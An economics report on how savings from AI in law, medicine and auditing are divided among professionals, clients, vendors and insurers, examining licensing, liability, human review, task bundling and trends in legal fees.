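Dental hygienists clean teeth and take X-rays. States differ over which services hygienists may perform and which are reserved for dentists, and they have changed these rules over time. Wing and Marier (2014), in *Effects of occupational regulations on the cost of dental services*, compared insurance claims across states and years and found that the restrictions raised the prices of basic dental services by about 12%. They also found that when insurers could pay hygienists directly, the share of people who used these services within a year rose by 3–4 percentage points.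 Dentists often help write the rules. In most states they hold the majority on the boards that license hygienists, according to NBER's *The Effect of Licensing on Dentists and Hygienists*.

Since 1984, 27 states have let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with an advanced degree, diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3–16%. It also found no sign that the rules affected quality or safety. Nurse practitioners earned more in states that gave them more independence, and doctors earned less, which suggests that the two compete for some of the same patients.

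However, a 2016 study by Stange, which used a national survey of medical spending, found that letting nurse practitioners prescribe drugs had minimal effect on prices or on how much care patients used. The study is cited in a 2024 research presentation from NCSBN, the association of American nursing regulators.

How insurers pay may explain part of the difference. Nurse practitioners earned about $129,000 on average, less than half what primary care doctors earned. But Gottlieb and Nicholson note that an insurer might pay the doctor's full rate for a visit to a nurse practitioner who works with a doctor, and 85% of it if she works alone. In the first case, the practice replaces the doctor's time with a nurse practitioner's, which costs less, and charges the insurer the same amount, as it can when AI saves a doctor's time.

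Defenders of licensing argue that it justifies these higher prices by protecting patients and clients. The evidence for that is thin, though not entirely negative. *Appendix C*, a list of studies compiled by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, includes one that found better quality among licensed real estate brokers, as measured by consumer complaints. Other studies on the list, of teachers, dentists and nurse practitioners, found no effect. The dental study, *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), measured quality by examining the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with stricter or looser rules.

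*The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, a review by the economist Morris Kleiner for IZA World of Labor, finds little evidence that licensing improves quality, health or safety in developed countries. Kleiner co-wrote many of the studies here, including the dental one. Miron (2026) goes further in *Freeing Workers to Work*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argues that the evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers.

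Loosening licensing rules may improve care in some cases. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* finds that parents rated their children's health higher after states let nurse practitioners work independently. One reason may be that more patients get care when more people can provide it.

Most of these studies compare one group of trained, licensed professionals with another, such as nurses with doctors on routine work, so they do not show that patients would be safe if anyone could practise medicine. Price effects of 3–16% are also modest next to the savings that AI might bring, but they measure the effect of one rule on a few simple services. A limit on the supply of surgeons could matter much more.

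### The AI vendor's share

The professional and the client also have to share the saving with the company that sells the AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier, which can charge firms both a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. Firms add a constant percentage to their unit costs, so a higher usage fee raises prices directly. With a higher access fee, fewer firms can afford to enter the market, and customers have less choice. The supplier usually raises its fees until firms are barely better off with AI than without it, so prices do not fall in line with the labour saved. If a regulator caps only one of the fees, the supplier raises the other.

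Suppose a single vendor sells the tool that cuts a matter from ten hours to eight. In the market with 100,000 licensed hours, the price depends on how many matters the lawyers can handle, so the vendor's fee would come out of the lawyers' income. If every lawyer uses the tool, the price falls to $3,500, which leaves $3,000 after support costs. A lawyer working without the tool would earn that $3,000 for ten hours' work, or $300 an hour. The vendor can charge up to $600 per matter, because a lawyer who pays that fee keeps $2,400 for eight hours' work, which is also $300 an hour.

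Clients would still save $500 per matter, but the lawyers would earn less than the $350 an hour they made before AI. None of them could do better by giving up the tool, because their competitors' use of it has already brought the price down. Similarly, in Athey and Scott Morton's model, when a firm's rivals adopt AI, the workers they no longer need push wages down, so a firm that didn't adopt it would also save money on labour. The AI supplier has to keep its fees low enough to persuade that firm to adopt.

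If several vendors sold similar tools, the fee would fall towards the cost of running them and the lawyers would keep most of the $600. Athey and Scott Morton expect that open models, which anyone can run, and companies that quickly copy the leaders may hold prices down. They also warn that a single bottleneck in the supply of chips, data or the software through which customers reach the AI can keep prices high. American lawyers, for example, do much of their research in two databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis, whose owners also sell AI tools. Competition among AI model developers could lower those owners' costs without lowering what they charge law firms.

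## How much of the saving do liability and human review use up?

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every citation in it, even if AI wrote it. The same is true of a doctor who signs a clinical note and a partner who signs an audit opinion. In practice, they spend some time checking the AI's work and bear the risk of any mistakes they miss. Both are part of the cost of supplying the service.

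### Who answers for a mistake

If a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the court can fine the lawyer, and the client can sue her and her firm for negligence. Most firms carry malpractice insurance, which covers legal costs, settlements and damages. The company that made the AI tool rarely pays. In May 2026 the trade publication Insurance Insider US reported that clients' negligence suits over AI-assisted legal work do not name the vendors, because vendors pass liability on to the firms that use their tools. Its source was Testudo, an agency that sells AI liability insurance. One exception is Orbital Witness (2024), a British company whose AI examines property documents for law firms. It announced a guarantee of its tool's accuracy, backed by the insurer First Title.

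Professional bodies in the US have told lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before using it for clients. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists such guidance from four states and from the American Bar Association, whose opinion also covers what lawyers may charge for AI-assisted work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) divides the duty into three parts: a lawyer must know how well a particular tool does a particular task, check the output in proportion to the risk, and certify the result. If checking is too expensive, she may turn the work down, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can check, redo everything herself, or check what she can and accept the risk on the rest. She may not rely on output that nobody has reviewed.

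This duty applies even to lawyers who had little to do with the draft. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules by filing a brief with invented authorities. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, and the judge fined only the other two.

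An injured patient must generally prove that the doctor had a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. American juries decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German courts rely heavily on an independent expert. In auditing, American standards make the partner in charge responsible for supervising the work, whatever tools the team uses. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance in June 2025 on how auditors should document their use of AI. In a review released at the same time, it found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality.

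### The cost of a checked task

When AI drafts the work and a professional reviews it, the cost of a task is

AI cost + (review hours × hourly rate) + expected loss from errors that survive review.

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. If one matter in 200 contains a serious mistake that costs $100,000, the expected loss is $500 per matter.

If the lawyer's time is valued at the $400 an hour that the client pays, the ten-hour matter above costs $4,000 in time and $500 in expected loss before AI, or $4,500. If AI drafts it for $20 and the lawyer needs four hours of review to keep the risk the same, the total is $20 + $1,600 + $500 = $2,120. The cost of drafting falls by 99.5%, but the total falls by only 53%, because review and expected loss still come to $2,100.

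How much of the saving remains depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the table, 5% of AI drafts at first contain a serious mistake, and a four-hour review catches nine in ten of these mistakes, which brings the risk back to its original 0.5%.

| Arrangement | AI | Lawyer's time | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | $4,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| AI draft, four-hour review | $20 | $1,600 | $500 | $2,120 |
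| AI draft, lawyer redoes the work | $20 | $4,000 | $500 | $4,520 |
| AI draft, no review | $20 | – | $5,000 | $5,020 |
| Draft errors fall to 1%, four-hour review | $20 | $1,600 | $100 | $1,720 |
| Draft errors fall to 1%, no review | $20 | – | $1,000 | $1,020 |

At a 5% error rate, using AI without review costs more than not using AI at all. Below about 1.8%, review costs more than the mistakes it would catch. But the cheapest arrangement in the table gives the client twice the original risk of a serious mistake, and a lawyer who chose it would breach her duty to review. She therefore has to keep charging for review even when, on these assumptions, it costs more than it saves.

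Better AI may also shorten review less than expected. In Lijo's model, a worker decides how long to check each draft. As errors become rarer, the worker checks less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate until the AI is good enough to need no checking. Each tenfold fall in the error rate removes the same amount of checking time, about 12 minutes if an error takes five minutes to find on average. Improving accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore saves as much checking time as improving it from 99% to 99.9%.

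A firm also has to find out how accurate its AI is. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, a firm that wanted to be 95% sure its error rate was below 1.8% would have to check about 170 drafts of the same kind and find no serious mistakes.

### How long does checking take?

The fullest measurements come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025). Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, which cost $361 at typical wages, and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt, which cost $86. GPT-5 alone was 474 times cheaper than an expert, but only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper once an expert had reviewed its work and redone the failures. These figures somewhat overstate the burden of reviewing AI because they leave out the review that human work often gets too.

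*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who used AI on GDPval tasks spent about 23% less time than experts working alone, even counting the time for prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The AI-assisted work also seems to have been better, since an AI system working by itself matched it only about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work, according to the AI model that judged the comparison. The experts may therefore have used some of the possible time saving to improve quality.

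*Parthenon Law* (2026) puts the cost of an AI system at $0.81 per legal matter, compared with an estimated $4,399 for a lawyer. The AI figure does not include human review. Four hours of review at the paper's rate of $349 an hour would cost about 1,700 times as much as the AI.

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) compared each clinician's AI-drafted notes with the same clinician's ordinary notes in 14 American emergency departments. Editing a note after the first draft took about as long either way, with a median difference of ten seconds. Any saving had to come from the first draft, which they did not include in their measure. In a different emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation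 Burden* found that documentation took 73 seconds (28%) less with a scribe.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 248 AI notes would take 3.1 hours, while typing the final versions from scratch would take about 17. Doctors also added 18,140 words to the drafts, which would take nearly six hours at the same typing speed. Reading and adding together would therefore take about half the original time, leaving a saving close to that in the ten-hour example. The doctors' real times might differ, since nobody reads or types at a constant speed in an emergency department.

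### Fines for invented citations

Courts have made unchecked AI work expensive for some lawyers. Insurance Insider US reports that Testudo had counted 720 American incidents by May 2026 in which a court or professional body disciplined a lawyer for filing material invented by AI. The highest fine was $110,000. In April 2026, the elite firm Sullivan & Cromwell came under scrutiny for a filing with more than 40 errors and false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them.

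*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that such penalties, together with malpractice suits and damage to reputation, keep lawyers checking, because failing to check costs them more than checking does. The running total of incidents shows that plenty of lawyers still don't check, though it is small next to the number who use AI. Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier.

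Fines alone would give a weak reason to check. A $10,000 fine justifies $1,600 of review only if the lawyer would otherwise have at least a 16% chance of being fined. The risk of losing the case or the client is probably a stronger reason. Invented citations are among the easiest errors to catch, and the ABA Journal describes a new category of software that catches them. Such tools could shorten the review, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the argument is any good.

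### Jurors and the second reading

Most malpractice claims settle out of court or take years to try, so researchers have tested how jurors might treat AI by giving volunteers invented cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was half when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI found it and the radiologist disagreed.

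A radiologist can reduce the risk of liability by taking the time to read each scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 participants. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when he had read it twice. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower liability.

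Even if lawsuits are rare, the second reading can be worth its cost. Suppose it takes $10 of the radiologist's time, a lost lawsuit costs $1 million, and the jurors' votes reflect the chance of losing. The second reading then saves an average of $220,000 per lawsuit, so it pays for itself if one scan in 22,000 leads to such a suit. A radiologist who read each scan once before AI would then read it twice and work more slowly.

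The fear of contradicting AI can also raise costs. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, points out that radiologists who go along with a doubtful AI warning to protect themselves send patients for more scans and tests. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong seems to reduce the radiologist's legal risk. In the earlier experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told the AI's error rate.

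Liability does not always discourage doctors from using AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave American and German adults, and German doctors, a case in which a patient was harmed after chemotherapy. When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups judged a doctor who accepted the advice more reasonable than one who rejected it. American adults rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice were rated about equally. The American results, which match those of a 2021 experiment, suggest that following AI advice to give standard care is legally safe, and that a doctor who rejects it needs good reasons and time to write them down.

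### What insurers charge

So far, most insurers have neither cut premiums to reflect any drop in errors nor left firms to bear the expected loss by refusing to cover AI. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, the broker Sean Burke says that the vast majority of law firms' malpractice policies do not exclude AI, and that underwriters expect to cover firms that use it properly. He doubts that insurers would cover a claim over an unchecked brief full of invented cases, since they could argue that filing it was not a legal service.

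A few insurers have begun excluding AI from their coverage. Hamilton did so in some professional policies in 2024, and Berkley wrote an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had seen broad exclusions in policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November 2026 such clauses were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

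An exclusion makes the firm pay for an AI mistake instead of the insurer, while the chance of a mistake stays the same. A firm with hundreds of lawyers can absorb a $100,000 loss, but a lawyer who works alone may have to review more carefully or avoid AI, which would weaken the kind of small competitor that might have undercut the big firms. Insurers might instead charge extra to cover AI, as the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin suggests in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Burke forecasts that firms without written rules for AI will lose access to the best terms within 12 to 18 months, which is the nearest thing to a discount.

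Malpractice premiums for American doctors rose in 2025 for the seventh year in a row, according to Henry's *For 7th straight year, medical liability insurance premiums climb* (American Medical Association). Fewer mistakes might not reverse this trend. Figures that the malpractice insurer MCIC presented at a public hearing in Maryland show that the number of payments made on doctors' behalf has fallen sharply over three decades, while the average payment has kept rising. If AI prevented a tenth of the remaining claims, a one-ninth rise in the average payment would cancel the saving.

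### Could better AI shrink the review?

Critics of the current rules argue that they make clients pay for an expensive professional even where that person adds little. Defenders of the rules answer that human review protects clients who cannot judge the work themselves, and that the amount of review will shrink as AI improves.

Defenders of human review have good evidence that it catches serious errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI in medical documentation. In one, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. About 1.5% of sentences in AI-drafted notes are invented, but 44% of those could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Missing information is more common, and it is harder to notice because the reviewer has to remember something that isn't on the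 page.

The critics can point to work where review finds no errors. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI model drafted 140 short financial briefs from company filings without error. A stronger model checked 20 of them line by line and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as using the stronger one alone. But copying figures from filings is much easier to get right, and to check, than advising a client whether to settle.

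The same experiment shows why firms cannot assume their AI is reliable. Lijo told the reviewing model that 3% of drafts contained an error, when 30% did. The model checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they also have to decide how far to trust a draft.

Medicine has the best example of safely reducing human review. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers with far fewer readings. Screening suits this kind of test because doctors can later establish who had cancer. Lawyers and auditors rarely get such a clear answer, so it is harder for them to show that less checking is safe.

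Insurance might eventually replace some review. The ABA Journal reports that the reinsurer Munich Re already sells law firms cover for losses caused by AI tools. But the premium has to cover the expected loss. In the ten-hour example, an insurer would need to charge more than $5,000 to cover an unreviewed draft with a 5% chance of a serious mistake, so the lawyer's $1,600 review is cheaper. If the chance fell to 0.5%, the cover might cost a little over $500, and the whole matter could cost about a quarter of what it costs with review. The client would see that saving only if the rules allowed a lawyer to deliver work she had insured but not read.

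## Why are routine tasks and expert judgement sold at one price?

Most clients never see a separate price for the part of the work that AI has made cheaper to do. Economists call it bundling when a seller offers several separable tasks together at one price. A lawyer writing a will asks about the client's family and property, explains points such as what would happen if a child died before the client, drafts the document, and charges one fee for all of it. A doctor examines a patient, decides on a treatment and writes the note, and the insurer pays one amount for the visit. In an audit, junior staff match invoices to payments and confirm bank balances, a partner judges whether the mistakes they found matter, and the company pays one fee for the signed opinion.

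AI is good at drafting wills, writing notes of medical visits and matching financial records, but only the will is much use without the rest of the service. A patient has no use for a note without the visit, and investors cannot rely on checked records until an auditor signs. A company that drafts wills can therefore sell them directly to the public, while one that offers only notes or only record checks has to sell them to doctors or auditors, who get the saving first.

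### A $3,000 estate plan

Suppose an estate plan (a will and the documents that go with it) costs a firm $3,000 to produce, $1,800 for drafting and $1,200 for advice, and competition has held the price at cost. AI then cuts the cost of drafting to $100, including checking. That is a 94% cut in the cost of drafting, but the cost of the whole plan falls by 57%, to $1,300. What the client pays depends on what other firms do.

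| What rivals do | Document alone | Document and advice | Firm's gain on the full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $3,000 | $1,700 |
| Cut the whole plan to cost | – | $1,300 | $0 |
| Sell drafting alone for $100 | $100 | up to $2,100 | up to $800 |
| Sell drafting for $100 and advice for $1,200 | $100 | $1,300 | $0 |

The $2,100 figure is for a client who thinks the advice is worth $2,000. She can buy the document from a rival for $100, so she won't pay the firm more than $2,100 for the full plan. The firm has to cut its price by at least $900 to keep her, even though she never buys from the rival. A client who thinks the advice is worth only $500 buys the document alone and pays $100 instead of $3,000. He would gain much less if rivals only cut the price of the whole plan to cost, because he would still have to pay $1,200 for advice he values at $500.

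For a client who wants both parts, competition over the whole plan is at least as good as competition over each part, and it is better if splitting the work adds a cost. Suppose the adviser needs an hour, at $400, to read a document somebody else drafted. Buying the two parts separately then costs $1,700, which is less than $3,000 but more than $1,300.

### Bundles that save money

The cost of that extra hour is one reason firms keep tasks together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and the boundaries of jobs, describes the trade-off. If a firm gives two tasks to one person, it pays for skills she doesn't use on the easier one, but if it splits them between two people, handing over the work takes time.

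Suppose a lawyer costs her firm $250 an hour, a paralegal costs $80, and drafting takes three hours. Delegating the drafting to the paralegal saves $510, which is worthwhile even if the lawyer spends an hour explaining what the client wants. If AI cuts drafting to 12 minutes, delegating it saves only $34 and the hour of explaining still costs $250, so it is cheaper for the lawyer to do the drafting herself. If AI instead makes the explaining quicker, firms can afford to divide the work more finely. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that quicker explaining alone can change which tasks make up a job, even if AI doesn't take over any of them.

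The economist Luis Garicano gives three reasons why some tasks are expensive to separate. First, firms often can't predict which tasks a customer will need. Garicano's example in *The task is not the job* is a routine customer service call that uncovers a harder problem. A request for a simple will can also turn up a stepchild or a house abroad. Second, doing one task can make a person better at another, so a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Third, somebody has to be responsible if AI drafts a document, a human signs it and something goes wrong.

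Clients seem to care whether a provider is regulated. In a 2025 survey of people who had used legal services in England and Wales, 89% said this was important and 84% said the same of price, according to Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services*.

Insurers also care whether a lawyer handles all or only part of a case. New Law Journal's *Bundle up* (2023) reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, feared that splitting a case between lawyer and client could make insurance much more expensive, because the client might make a mistake on their share and then sue the lawyer. *Beware of the risks involved in unbundled legal services*, by the insurance broker Howden, adds that the more a solicitor does on part of a case, the greater the risk of being treated as responsible for all of it.

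### Bundles that protect income

Other bundles last because clients cannot take part of the work elsewhere. Only a licensed accountant can sign an audit opinion, so an audit firm can insist on checking the records itself and charge for it. This is justified if the partner cannot trust anyone else's checks. But if the company's own AI could match invoices just as reliably, insisting would mainly protect the firm's income. The company would have trouble telling whether the extra checks were needed, because an audit is a credence good, meaning one whose quality and necessity buyers cannot easily judge even after paying for it.

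Routine work also pays for partners' salaries, junior lawyers' training and the firm's profit. Suppose a partner has four junior lawyers who each bill 1,500 hours a year at $100 an hour more than they cost. That brings in $600,000 to cover all three. If AI halves the juniors' hours and rates stay the same, the firm loses $300,000 of that. Its partners would then want to raise the price of their judgement or keep charging for the hours that AI saved.

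Some of that $600,000 pays for training and isn't rent. Juniors learn by doing routine work, and a firm that doesn't train them will run short of senior lawyers. In the estate plan example, if $300 of the $1,800 for drafting paid for senior staff and training, advice sold alone would have to cost $1,500. A client who bought both parts separately would then pay $1,600, not $1,300.

Keeping the bundle together does not guarantee that training will continue, however. In Gans's model, protecting a bundle can preserve the senior job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task. A firm could then train fewer people while still charging for a full plan, including an amount that once paid for training.

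### When AI breaks a bundle

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks is cheap, so AI takes over one and the worker keeps only the other. In a strong bundle, separating them is expensive, so AI only assists and the professional still sells the whole service. Bundling then protects the worker's share of the revenue but does not by itself lower the client's bill.

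Travel agents had a weak bundle, meaning that their routine work could easily be separated from their expert advice. Once people could book flights online, most of them no longer needed an agent, and employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Some of that rise may have happened only because the worst-paid agents left.

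Garicano finds both kinds of bundle in accounting. American government forecasters expect accountant and auditor jobs to grow by 5% by 2034 and bookkeeping and auditing clerk jobs to fall by 6%. He attributes the difference to accountants interpreting tax law for particular clients, signing audits and carrying the legal risk. Forecasts are weak evidence, but this one contradicts a well-known 2013 study that put the chance of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%.

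In a July 2026 talk, Garicano argued that workers should fear the unbundling of their jobs into separate tasks more than automation (summarized in Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026). If AI makes those tasks easy to coordinate, little is left of the job, many more people can do what remains, and workers' rents collapse. Clients would gain, though licensing could delay this.

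### When the remaining task becomes more valuable

Losing a task can also make the rest of the job worth more. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses an older idea named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When every part of a service has to go well, the quality of the whole is the product of the qualities of the parts, so one bad part reduces the value of the others.

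Suppose a lawyer has ten hours to split between drafting an estate plan and advising on it. The quality of each part is the hours she spends on it divided by ten, and the quality of the plan is the product of the two. If she spends five hours on each, the plan's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine drafts at a quality of 0.5, the same as hers, she can spend all ten hours on advice, and the plan's quality doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Even a machine that drafted worse than she did, at 0.3, would raise the plan's quality to 0.3.

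The same arithmetic makes her harder to replace. At the start, a machine that took over the advice would have improved the plan if its quality was above 0.25, because she could then have spent all her time on drafting. Now that she spends all her time on the advice, a machine would need a quality above 1 to improve the plan. A firm might still choose a worse machine because it costs less than she does. Gans and Goldfarb's result that workers' income can rise applies to partial automation.

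The lawyer in this example still works ten hours, so her client gets a better plan for the same bill, which is a gain if the client wanted better advice. If the old advice was good enough, the lawyer could stop after five hours and charge half as much, but under a fixed fee or a bundled price she has little reason to.

AI's effect on pay also depends on whether it takes over the easy or the hard part of a job. David Autor and Neil Thompson compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell, as Harford (2025) recounts in *Whose job is safe from AI?*. Gans explains why in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If software removes routine bookkeeping, the remaining clerks have to solve problems and deal with clients, and fewer people are qualified to do that. If software removes the most demanding part,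 more people can do the rest, and pay falls.

AI that takes over routine work could leave clients paying for fewer hours at a higher rate. AI that takes over expert work could lower prices more, for instance if it let a nurse practitioner handle cases that used to need a doctor and insurers paid less for the visit.

Automation tends to break up a bundle when clients know beforehand that they need the automated task, can use it without the rest of the service and don't need a professional to take responsibility for it. A standard will for someone with one house and two adult children nearly meets these conditions. The remaining task tends to gain value when the result depends on it, extra attention improves it and few people can do it, as with the judgement in a difficult audit.

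Cheap tasks can also end up in new bundles. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) studied job postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Postings that involved AI listed slightly more tasks than others and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. Bigger or harder projects could explain the higher budgets, so the difference does not show that any single task became more expensive.

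### Hiring a lawyer for part of a case

If bundling only protects professionals' income, clients should stop buying the bundle once they can buy the parts separately, but many should keep buying it if it saves money. Law offers a partial test, because lawyers in England and the United States can agree to do only part of the work on a case and leave the rest to the client, which is called limited-scope or unbundled work.

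In the English survey, 21% of clients bought only part of a legal service in 2025, the highest share on record. The share fell to 19% in 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Most consumers think they should keep interest from client accounts*. It was 32% in employment disputes. In probate, the legal work of settling a dead person's estate, it fell from 39% to 27% in a year. Most clients still buy the whole service, and AI has not yet visibly led many more to split it. But the survey covers only people who used legal services, so it may miss anyone who did all the work with a chatbot.

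Some of the obstacles are practical. Insurers are unsure how to price the risk of unbundled work because it has no agreed definition, as Solicitor News reported when the Law Society dropped some of its earlier caution. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, found that its insurance and conduct rules are adequate for such work, provided everyone knows who is responsible for what. Its research, described in Legal Futures' *BSB* (2026), also identified a model close to the estate-plan example, in which an unregulated company sells a legal product to the public and hires a lawyer for specific tasks. Many such companies had not considered using barristers because they didn't know that clients could hire one directly.

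Two randomized trials in Massachusetts tested whether limited legal help works as well as full representation. In both, legal aid lawyers offered full representation to some tenants facing eviction, while the others could get only limited help. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports that in one trial, about two thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the rest. That trial covered only 129 cases, according to J-PAL's *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

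*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports the other trial, which ran in a specialist housing court and found no significant benefit from full representation. In the first trial, as Greiner and colleagues note in a set of slides, the lawyers sought out and screened tenants and fought their cases aggressively. In the housing court trial, tenants had to come forward themselves, and the lawyers preferred to broker deals. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, suggests that the court's own mediators, who pressed both sides to settle, may have left a full-time lawyer with less to add.

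Neither trial measured what clients would pay. But they suggest that a client can safely buy less of a lawyer's time where the court helps people through the process, and that a cheap document is a poor substitute for a lawyer when the other side contests the case.

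## Have legal fees fallen since lawyers adopted AI?

American law firms have raised their hourly rates faster than inflation and billed more hours since lawyers began using generative AI. Yet experiments leave little doubt that AI saves time on many legal tasks.

### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal work. The researchers timed law students on realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and graded the results blind. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, by as much as 32% according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Legal Work Impact Likely on Speed, Not Quality, Study Says*, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Schwarcz told Bloomberg Law that clients should already expect that "either you're paying much less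 or you're getting much more".

Later tools improved the work as well. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal tool that grounds its answers in a database of legal sources. In the working paper, as described in LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), 127 students completed six assignments. On five, o1-preview cut the time by 12–28% and Vincent by 14–37%. Quality rose on four, by 10–28% with o1-preview and 8–15% with Vincent, but neither tool raised it on the only contract task, a non-disclosure agreement. The o1-preview answers contained 11 hallucinations and the Vincent answers three.

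The published version reports productivity gains of 50–130%. Time savings cannot explain all of that, since even the largest, 37%, would raise output per hour by only 59%. The rest presumably reflects better work, which does not reduce the hours billed. Two law firms helped pay for the study, while OpenAI and Vincent's owner provided only free access.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a newer trial with about 100 students. Those who used AI to distil a legal rule from several sources did 50–70% better than the others and finished sooner. Everyone then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. All the students then had 20 minutes to revise their memos with AI, which improved the weaker drafts but made some of the stronger ones worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* identifies the model as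 Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had replaced by the time the study came out.

The time AI saves also depends on the tool's design. *Building a Better Lawyer*, by Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, found that 206 students worked 30% faster when AI highlighted the important passages in legal complaints. AI summaries of the same complaints saved no time.

The participants were all students doing prepared tasks. A practising lawyer also has to find out what the client needs and is liable for any error she misses, so she may save less time, though newer models may save her more.

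### Higher rates and more hours

Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), written with Georgetown University's law school, found that worked rates at 184 firms rose by an average of 7.3% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Worked rates are roughly the hourly prices that clients agree to pay. The average firm also billed 1.9% more hours, and its profit grew by 13%. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and sells AI tools, so it benefits if firms believe they must spend more on technology, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what they charge.

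The table adds two quarters from Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026).

| Change from a year earlier | All of 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rates | +7.3% | +7.1% | +7.0% |
| Hours billed | +1.9% | +3.3% | +2.7% |
| Hours billed per lawyer | – | +0.4% | −0.4% |
| Direct costs, mainly lawyers' pay | +8.2% | +8.2% | +8.1% |
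| Overheads | – | +7.2% | +8.3% |

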